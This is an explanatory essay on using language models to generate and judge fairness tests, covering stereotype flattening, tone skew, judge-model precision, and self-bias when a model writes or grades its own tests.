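*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people with answers from four models told to respond as members of 16 groups. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. For example, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three of the five categories the researchers used.

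When the models were prompted to answer as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers also tended to be more like outsiders' imitations than like what members of the group wrote. In response to a question about immigration, GPT-4's answer as a person with impaired vision mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues explain that outsiders often write the online text about a group, and that training rewards a model for producing the most likely text.

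BTC-SAM's examples show a similar tendency. The paper's three test pairs about disability all focus on the disability itself: a sign language interpreter, a blind student's tactile paintings and a curriculum adapted to a student's needs. Three pairs are too few to judge the whole set, but none of them tests what disabled people write on other subjects, such as complaints about late deliveries, which a classifier will also process.

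Newer models still have such habits. For *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion, and left the model to choose the rest. The researchers measured how much a fixed trait a raised the chance of another trait b:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Le Jeune and colleagues used lift to measure how much more common a trait was in one group of characters than among all characters. If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 10% of the Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2. They kept only statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, and asked 247 people in the UK which of them reinforced harmful stereotypes. Each model produced 20 to 45 associations that the panel considered harmful. For example, 12 of the 23 models linked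 Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts.

A tester who let any of these models choose the occupation would probably get too many non-binary artists and too few non-binary accountants. Larger or more capable models did not produce fewer harmful associations, so choosing one would not have helped. The gaps would also depend on the language, because roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages.

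Even a small change in the prompt can shift a model's vocabulary. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories by 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compared requests that differed only in whether the story was for a son or a daughter. Stories for sons used 8.5% more words for agency (such as acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer for communion (warmth and connection to others) than stories for daughters. All 15 models with enough usable stories leaned the same way.

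These differences are modest, and word counts measure them imperfectly. When reviewers rated 50 matched pairs of stories, their ratings correlated with the word counts at 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency. The sons' stories therefore may not have had more active heroes.

The effect of such a slant depends on the design of the test. BTC-SAM rewrites each sentence for the other groups, so the slant mainly affects which subjects the sentences cover. GPT-HateCheck uses different messages for different groups, so the slant could directly distort a comparison between them.

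Generators also add traits that the prompt didn't specify. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), several older models generated descriptions of people from personality-test answers alone. Most of these people were white and heterosexual, although about 30% of GPT-4o's were LGBTQ+ and 35% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were Asian. A tester who asks for sentences about disabled people may therefore get few about disabled people who are also black or gay. The effect is probably smaller in single sentences, which often don't mention such traits.

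### Too many cheerful sentences

Generators also tend to write positive sentences. Kocielnik and colleagues used VADER, a program that estimates sentiment from a list of words, to compare BiasTestGPT's sentences with other test sets. They report the shares of positive and negative sentences, and the rest are neutral.

| Test set | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasTestGPT | 61.6% | 29.5% | 8.9% |
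| Templates | 37.8% | 33.4% | 28.8% |
| StereoSet | 33.8% | 24.3% | 41.9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 33.0% | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| Winogender | 25.7% | 27.9% | 46.4% |

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the positive tone comes from OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less toxic. BTC-SAM's first drafts were positive even more often, at 78% to 93%.

BiasTestGPT has about as many negative sentences as the other sets but fewer neutral ones. This may be partly because its sentences are longer and so more likely to include an emotional word.

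Neutral sentences are important because a strongly worded sentence can hide a bias. Many classifiers calculate a raw value z and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that naming one group instead of another always lowers z by 1. For a neutral sentence, z might fall from 1 to 0, which lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.50. With τ at 0.2, the pair fails. For a very positive sentence, z might fall from 4 to 3, which lowers the score only from 0.98 to 0.95, so the pair passes. The classifier is equally biased in both cases, but a test set full of very positive sentences would miss the bias. The same problem occurs with very negative sentences, whose scores are close to 0.

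Kardkovács and colleagues write that their reversed sentences ensure equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, but this can be true only within the lexical rewordings, because the other 2,323 test cases came from prompts that didn't ask for reversals. If the same share of those were positive as in the first drafts, and every reversal worked, between 61% and 67% of the final set would still be positive. That would be an improvement, but about the same as BiasTestGPT's share.

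Reversed sentences are also a poor substitute for the negative text that people write. In one original sentence, a man strolls down a street and admires the bustling city. In the reversed version, he stands still on the sidewalk, "detesting the calm city life around him". An emotion classifier labeled the male and female versions of this sentence differently, but few reviews or comments resemble it.

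Testers would do better to ask the generator for complaints, neutral reports and praise separately and to give the failure rate for each. They would then see whether the bias depends on tone, without assuming that one mixture is right for every use.

### Stereotypes in the worked examples

Some stereotypes in generated tests come from the prompts rather than the generator. Kardkovács and colleagues put several into BTC-SAM's prompts. Their worked examples for concept terms describe men as "skillful" drivers and women as "uncertain" ones, men as "assertive" and women as "emotional", and Jewish people as "greedy".

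GPT-3.5's own terms follow the same pattern, with "leader" and "confident" for men and "nurturer" and "compassionate" for women. It might have produced these terms without the examples, but examples can affect the content, as the weightlifters in LaMDA's rewrites showed.

A test for stereotypes arguably has to contain them. To find out whether a classifier treats Jewish bankers worse than Christian ones, a tester needs sentences about Jewish bankers. BTC-SAM prompts an LLM for concept terms relevant to discrimination or stereotypes, so "banker" is the kind of term the researchers wanted.

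This defence works when both sentences in a pair contain the stereotyped detail. If the Jewish and the Christian character are both bankers, the job can't explain a difference in scores. The defence doesn't work for the athlete who plays basketball as a Christian and Kabaddi as a Muslim, because the stereotyped detail, the sport, changes along with the religion.

A fairness test made only of stereotypes is not enough, because it would leave out ordinary sentences like "I am a gay man", which Jigsaw's early classifier got wrong.

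Telling the generator to avoid stereotypes would therefore be a mistake when it chooses concept terms, but it might help when it fills in the other details. Le Jeune and colleagues compared three prompts for their stories. Asking for diverse and inclusive characters had little effect on the number of harmful associations, while forbidding stereotypical depictions tended to reduce it. Nobody appears to have tried forbidding them in BTC-SAM's rewriting step, where it might prevent some of the changes to food and sport.

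### Removing the group from real text

Fryer and colleagues avoided much of the problem by prompting LaMDA only to remove mentions of groups from real comments, so it did not have to generate what a Muslim or a transgender person would do or say. The comments could still contain stereotypes, but these came from the people whose writing the classifier was meant to classify.

LaMDA still had to generate a replacement for the group. In one rewrite that the researchers present as a successful, neutral substitution, LaMDA replaced "Muslim" with "American". Many Muslims are American, so the replacement is neutral only to someone who thinks of the two as separate. This substitution resembles GPT-3.5's use of "American" for white people.

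This method also can't test a group that the available comments rarely mention. It reduces inherited stereotypes but still produces invalid pairs, because LaMDA often failed to remove every reference to the group.

### Reviewers from the groups concerned

Felkner and colleagues conclude that people who have experienced how a group is treated are essential for building these tests. Their results support this for choosing which stereotypes to test. The respondents reported things that GPT-3.5 missed or reversed, and the phrases it extracted were especially poor for lesbian, bisexual, pansexual and asexual people.

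Having members of a group review finished pairs plausibly helps, but there is less evidence for it. BTC-SAM's researchers were unsure whether "Friday school" was a mistake, and a Muslim reviewer could probably have settled the question. But none of these studies compared how many bad pairs group members and outsiders catch.

Someone who reviews 1,000 pairs can spot a false detail more easily than a missing situation, so it makes sense to ask members of the group what to test before generating anything. A single panel also can't represent the whole group. The Jewish respondents were overwhelmingly white and American, and too few of them described stereotypes about smaller Jewish communities for the researchers to report separate results. Reviewing is also distressing, because annotators may spend hours reading about hatred of people like themselves.

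A language model could spare them some of that, but it may miss the same things as the generator. Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate how harmful the associations were. The models' average ratings correlated with the human panel's at 0.62, but the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about income, education and employment. Many of the harmful associations in the stories were about these subjects.

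### Using several generators

Mixing sentences from several generators would dilute stereotypes that only a few of them produce. *StereoTales* suggests that this would work for some stereotypes, since three quarters of the harmful associations appeared in fewer than half of the 23 models. For example, only three models linked women with administrative jobs.

But the other quarter appeared in at least half of the models, and some appeared in all of them. No mixture of these models would remove the excess of non-binary artists. Similarly, in the bedtime stories, all 15 models with enough data shifted their balance of words in the same direction for sons.

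Using several generators is more useful for finding problems than for fixing them. If a classifier fails 4% of the pairs from one generator and 12% of the pairs from another, the tester knows that the choice of generator matters and can look for the reason. Similar rates are weaker evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the generators may share gaps. BTC-SAM includes test sets from both GPT-3.5 and Llama, which could have been compared to check its argument.

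### Comparing the tests with real text

Fryer and colleagues recommend using generated text to supplement other data, not replace it. Real text from the setting where the classifier will work can show which situations the generator has left out. A tester could sort the real text and the generated pairs by subject and tone, then compare what share of each falls into each category.

If the generated set has some pairs in every category, the tester can correct the overall failure rate without writing new ones:

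corrected rate = Σ (share of real text in category c) × (failure rate in category c)

In the earlier example, this correction gives 5.6% instead of 2.9%. But if the set has 1,000 pairs, only 50 cover the situations where the classifier is biased, so the estimate is rough. If 10 of those 50 fail, a 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 3.3% to 7.9%. Writing more pairs for that category would narrow the interval, but the formula can't correct for a category with no pairs.

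Real text is biased too. Online comments overrepresent frequent commenters and may mention a group mostly in toxic ways. ToxiGen's even split between toxic and harmless sentences was meant to counter that second imbalance. Testers should therefore use real text to learn what people write about, but still include enough harmless sentences about every group.

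## When the model that writes the tests is also tested or acts as judge

A program can compare the labels or scores a classifier returns for a pair of test inputs, but a chatbot returns text. If it gives different advice to a Catholic engineer than to engineers in general, someone has to decide whether the difference shows bias. Researchers often give this job to a language model, known as a judge model. One model, or several from the same company, may then write the questions, answer them and judge the answers.

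### Two questions and a judge

In *Meta-Fair*, Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025) automated all of these steps. They applied metamorphic testing to chat models using 14 relations, each of which describes how to change a question and what should stay the same in the answer.

The simplest relation pairs a question about the key skills of an engineer with one about the key skills of a Catholic engineer, and the two answers should not differ in substance. In another relation, which leaves less room for interpretation, the model rates from 1 to 5 how reliable a homeless person is as a source of information, then does the same for a landlord. The test fails if the ratings differ by 3 or more.

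Each test has three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini receives a relation, a type of bias and an identity term, and writes both questions. The second must change the group without otherwise changing what the question asks.
2. The model under test answers both. For open questions, it has to give a list of at most 100 words and avoid naming the group, so that the judge will concentrate on the content.
3. For ten of the relations, the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, decides whether the answers show bias and explains why, citing passages from them. For the other four, a program compares the ratings, choices or rankings.

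At first, language models also chose the identity terms. Models such as GPT-4o picked "non-binary" and "bisexual" too often, so the researchers switched to a fixed catalogue of terms.

Together, the experiments used 12 models and about 7,900 questions, or 3,950 pairs. The main experiment ran 3,350 pairs on 11 models. The system flagged 29% of these 36,850 runs as biased. The rate ranged from 21% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 47% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B.

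The 29% depends heavily on the mix of relations. The system flagged 3% of the runs that asked for ratings, but 85% of those that asked the model to complete a sentence, such as one about the aspirations of a child or of a child from a poor family. Using more rating questions and fewer sentence completions would have made the same models look much fairer.

### What the 92% precision leaves out

Two of the researchers reviewed 670 flagged runs and found an average precision of 92%, where precision is the share of flagged cases that really are biased. This figure excludes 86 runs that they considered invalid. In 57 of these, the question was flawed. For example, one follow-up asked for tips on personal development "from a Taoist perspective", which is a request for different advice. In the other 29, the answer was flawed, such as when a model took the name "Krishna" or "Moses" to mean the religious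 figure. If these 86 runs, which the system had also flagged, count as errors, the reviewers confirmed only about 80% of the flags.

The reviewers also knew that the system had flagged every case they reviewed, which may have made them more likely to see bias. In an earlier experiment, they labeled all 470 pairs, whether or not a judge had flagged them. Llama's precision in that experiment was 76% on the seven relations in which the judge compares two answers, compared with an average of about 95% on the same relations in the later review. However, the earlier answers all came from one model, so knowing that the cases were flagged may not explain the whole difference.

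For one relation, it isn't clear which answer counts as biased. The model gives three tips for, say, a pansexual athlete, then says whether the same tips would suit any athlete. The expected answer is "Yes", and a "No" breaks the relation. But in one published example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking recommended reflection, sacred texts and community involvement to a Christian who wanted to grow as a person, then answered "Yes" when asked whether this was suitable general advice. Romero-Arjona and colleagues count that "Yes" as bias because it treats Christian practice as the norm. The precision for this relation was 74%, the lowest of the 14 relations.

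The judges' F1 scores also need a baseline for comparison. On the 470 pairs, Llama scored 0.77 and the best vote among three models scored 0.79, averaged over the "biased" and "unbiased" labels and weighted by how common each label is. Since 65% of the pairs were unbiased, a judge that never flagged bias would score about 0.51. It would also give the right verdict for 65% of the pairs, compared with 78% for Llama.

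Seeing both answers helps a judge find bias. A model might describe an engineer as analytical and a female engineer as empathetic, and neither description looks bad by itself. On average, nine judges caught 83% of the biased cases when they saw both answers and 40% when they saw only the second. But seeing both answers also lowered their precision from 74% to 58%, probably because two answers to an open question nearly always differ in some way. A control for this is to show the judge two answers to the same question and count how often it reports bias. Romero-Arjona and colleagues repeated whole tests and found that the verdicts on open questions often changed, but they don't report this control.

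These figures leave out biases that no test reached. Suppose a chatbot is biased in 100 kinds of situation, the generator writes questions about 40 of them, and the judge catches two thirds of those. The test would find about 27 of the 100, and its precision could still be 92%. *Meta-Fair* also covers only five types of bias, which don't include race, age or disability.

### Translation tests that favour their author

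The gaps would be worse if a generator tended to miss the situations that its own family of models handles badly. There is evidence of something similar in translation. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated every text into English, and the researchers ranked the translations, with 1 as the best rank. They defined self-bias as

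self-bias = (model's average rank on its own test) − (its average rank on the other models' tests)

A negative self-bias means that a model does better on its own test than on the others. When each model both wrote the texts and judged the translations, Gemini's average rank was 1.222 on its own test, 1.509 on GPT-4.1's and 1.457 on Claude's. The last two average 1.483, so Gemini's self-bias was 1.222 − 1.483 = −0.261.

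To find out how much of this came from the writing, Xu and colleagues also ranked the translations with MetricX-QE, a scoring program unrelated to the three models.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the tests | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the tests and judged | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When a model both wrote the tests and judged the answers, it always ranked itself first. Writing the tests seems to account for most of GPT-4.1's self-bias, about half of Gemini's and a small part of Claude's. The other models' rankings are only a proxy for true quality, since those models may also be biased.

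Xu and colleagues trace this self-bias to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. Some texts broke down into repeated phrases, including 22.3% of Gemini's and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's. A model translated its own broken texts better than the other models did. None of Claude's texts broke down, but its self-bias was the largest when it also acted as judge, perhaps because it recognised and preferred its own style.

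More varied texts reduced the self-bias that came from writing alone. From each set of 200 texts, the researchers picked the 50 most like the rest and the 50 least like them. Using the more varied 50 changed this bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. About two thirds of the effect remained for Gemini and GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 also acted as judge, the variety made no significant difference to its self-bias.

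Most of the fairness tests described so far are in English, and the models write more varied text in English. When the three models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed within ±0.15 and had no consistent direction. In a separate experiment with chatbot questions in English, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but −0.205 for GPT-4.1, almost the same as in Bemba (−0.218), so using English does not always prevent self-bias.

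### Wrong answers in the answer key

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found self-bias in English-language exams too. They had seven models write questions with answers, then compared each model's score on its own exam with its score on one written by people. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each score by the average score of a group of models. Average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. With the maths figure, a model that scored at the group average on the human-written exam would score about 10% above average on its own.

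Most of this self-bias came from mistakes in the answer key. A model that gets an answer wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and gets credit for it. The researchers estimate that such mistakes caused 67% of the self-bias in maths and 80% in language understanding. The choice of topics caused 18% and 11%, and writing style caused the rest.

Counterfactual pairs don't have an answer key, so the largest cause of bias toward the generator's own model mostly disappears. It remains in tests like ToxiGen and GPT-HateCheck, where each message has an expected label. If the generator writes a hostile message that is labeled harmless, a classifier built on the same model may make the same mistake and be scored as correct.

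To reduce self-bias, Yuan and colleagues have several models work on each other's exams. The models share lists of topics, paraphrase each other's questions and use each other's answers to correct the answer keys. A program then combines the exams, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined result. Across all their experiments, the method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written exams from 0.655 to 0.833.

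Pooling the exams reduced self-bias the most. In maths, repairing individual exams lowered it only from 0.121 to 0.100, while pooling the repaired exams lowered it to 0.022 and the weighting lowered it further to 0.014. A fairness tester could also pool sentences from several generators, although this would not add the kinds of sentences that all of them miss.

### Whether this applies to fairness

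Both studies measured models' performance, not their fairness. Familiar text can only help a model translate, but in a fairness test it could make a classifier built on the generator's model family look either more or less fair.

The classifier would look fairer than it is if the generator left out the situations in which the whole model family is biased. It would also look fairer if the generator's sentences were so easy for it to classify that nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, where bias has little visible effect. But if the generator and the classifier had learned the same stereotypes, the sentences might contain exactly the associations that the classifier reacts to, which would make its failure rate higher than on a test from another source.

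A tester could measure the effect by having two models each write a test and running both tests on classifiers built on each model. Here are some invented failure rates:

| | Sentences by model A | Sentences by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier built on A | 6% | 10% |
| Classifier built on B | 12% | 11% |

The first classifier fails 6 percentage points less often than the second on A's sentences, but only 1 point less often on B's. If it made no difference who wrote the sentences, the two gaps should be about the same, so authorship accounts for the 5-point difference. Comparing the gaps allows for one test being harder than the other.

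### A generator that takes its own test

In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o mini writes the tests and is also one of the three models tested. The system, CAFFE, uses a program rather than a judge model to measure how similar the two answers in each pair are. The program uses latent semantic analysis, a method based on which words tend to occur together. A pair fails if the similarity is below 0.9.

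| Task | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 71.3% | 84.7% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment analysis | 87.1% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| Toxicity detection | 98.7% | 98.0% | 93.9% |

GPT-4o mini had the lowest failure rate on the first two tasks, as we would expect if a model does better on tests it wrote itself. But it is also newer and more capable than the other two models, and it had the highest failure rate on toxicity detection. We would need tests written by another model to measure how much authorship affected the results.

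The failure rates also depend on how the program compares the answers. The researchers tried three similarity measures and chose the one that flagged the most pairs. In that trial, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of 10,858 pairs. With a measure based on BERT, it never failed more than 6.3%. The researchers don't report having people check which of the failed pairs were really biased.

Many of the failures may be harmless. In one pair of prompts, the first is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the second is about how it affects the lives of straight men. Good answers would differ because gay men are more likely to be stereotyped as sensitive. The researchers acknowledge that not every difference in meaning is unfair and leave the final decision to the tester.

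### Keeping the generator out of the test

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these conflicts in *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing*. Their system, BiasLens, tests whether playing a role makes a model more biased. GPT-4o wrote 550 roles and 33,000 questions, and the researchers left GPT-4o out of the ten models they tested. One prompt tells the model to suppose it is an architect, then asks whether Asian or European architects produce more functional designs, and lets it decline to choose.

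A program can mark the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because GPT-4o had to write them so that the unbiased answer was always "No" or the last option, respectively. People who checked samples of these questions agreed with the expected answer about 94% of the time. Other questions ask for an explanation, such as why people with tattoos are often in gangs. GPT-4o mini judges each answer to these questions three times, and the majority verdict counts.

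Li and colleagues write that they did not test GPT-4o mini, but their results include it, so it must have judged its own answers. It was not obviously lenient, since it flagged its answers to 6,559 of the 10,972 "why" questions, and only one model had more answers flagged. Without a second judge, we can't tell whether it should have flagged more.

In a sample of 384 answers to "why" questions, people agreed with the judge on 80.7%. The judge missed only 2.6% of the biased answers, so most of the disagreements were false alarms. Since it flagged about half of the "why" answers, roughly a third of those flags may be wrong.

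### Judges from the same family

*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2027) contains the most relevant comparison of judges. In its system, one model answers a prompt, a second judges the answer against 15 ethical guidelines without seeing the prompt, and a third rewrites the answer until the judge accepts it. The researchers tried every combination of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in these three roles.

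| Answers the prompt | Rewrites the answer | Violations found by GPT-4o mini | Violations found by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 621 | 398 |
| GPT-4o mini | Claude | 613 | 368 |
| Claude | GPT-4o mini | 1,763 | 445 |
| Claude | Claude | 675 | 221 |

GPT-4o mini was the stricter judge throughout, even of its own answers. It found about 1.6 times as many violations as Claude did in GPT-4o mini's answers, and three to four times as many in Claude's answers. If GPT-4o mini were equally strict with every model, these ratios should be about the same. We would expect this difference if each judge favoured its own family.

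However, the counts appear to include violations from every round of rewriting. One answer took 144 rounds before GPT-4o mini accepted it, so a few such cases could account for much of the difference. A better comparison would use the two judges' verdicts on the first answers alone and have people label those answers too. The paper doesn't report human labels, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

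### Prompts kept because a model failed them

Parziale and colleagues also chose their prompts based on the answers those prompts produced. They started with 360 prompts covering nine types of bias. GPT-4o mini answered each prompt, and Claude judged the answer. If Claude labeled the answer unsafe, the researchers kept the prompt. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini rewrote the prompt to make a biased answer more likely, for example by asking about differences between groups, and the researchers repeated the test. They dropped a prompt after four unsuccessful rewrites, and ended up with 262 prompts.

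This is a sensible way to find hard cases for a system that repairs answers, which was the aim. But the resulting set can't show how common bias is. GPT-4o mini had given an unsafe answer to all 262 prompts, so its failure rate on them was 100% by design.

The share of prompts they kept, 73%, isn't a usable estimate either, because each prompt had up to five attempts to get an unsafe answer. A 23% chance on each attempt would be enough to produce that share. The rewrites were supposed to raise the chance each time, so the rate for the original prompts may have been below 23%.

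The researchers ran their system on both sets of prompts, and it did much worse on the selected set. With GPT-4o mini in all three roles, one round was enough for 230 of the 360 original prompts (64%) but only 43 of the 262 selected ones (16%). With Claude in all three roles, the share fell from 89% to 68%. The models were the same in both runs, so the drop came from the prompts. GPT-4o mini's share fell more, perhaps because the researchers had selected the prompts on which it failed. Selection can therefore distort a comparison between models as well as the overall rate.

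BiasLens has a milder form of this problem. Li and colleagues kept questions whether or not they produced biased answers, but had GPT-4o choose roles that were likely to discriminate and write questions meant to bring out bias. The ten models gave biased responses to 33% of these questions. This figure doesn't estimate the rate of bias in ordinary conversations, since few people ask a chatbot why one group is better than another.

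To estimate how common bias is, a tester has to choose the prompts before seeing any answers, draw them from real use, and include the ones the model passes in the count. Prompts that have produced bad answers are useful for checking whether a new version of a model fixes known faults. But chatbots don't always give the same answer twice. If a prompt produces a biased answer one time in five and the tester keeps it after a failure, the unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing it on the next run. The tester should therefore run the old version again alongside the new one, to see how much of the apparent improvement is due to chance.
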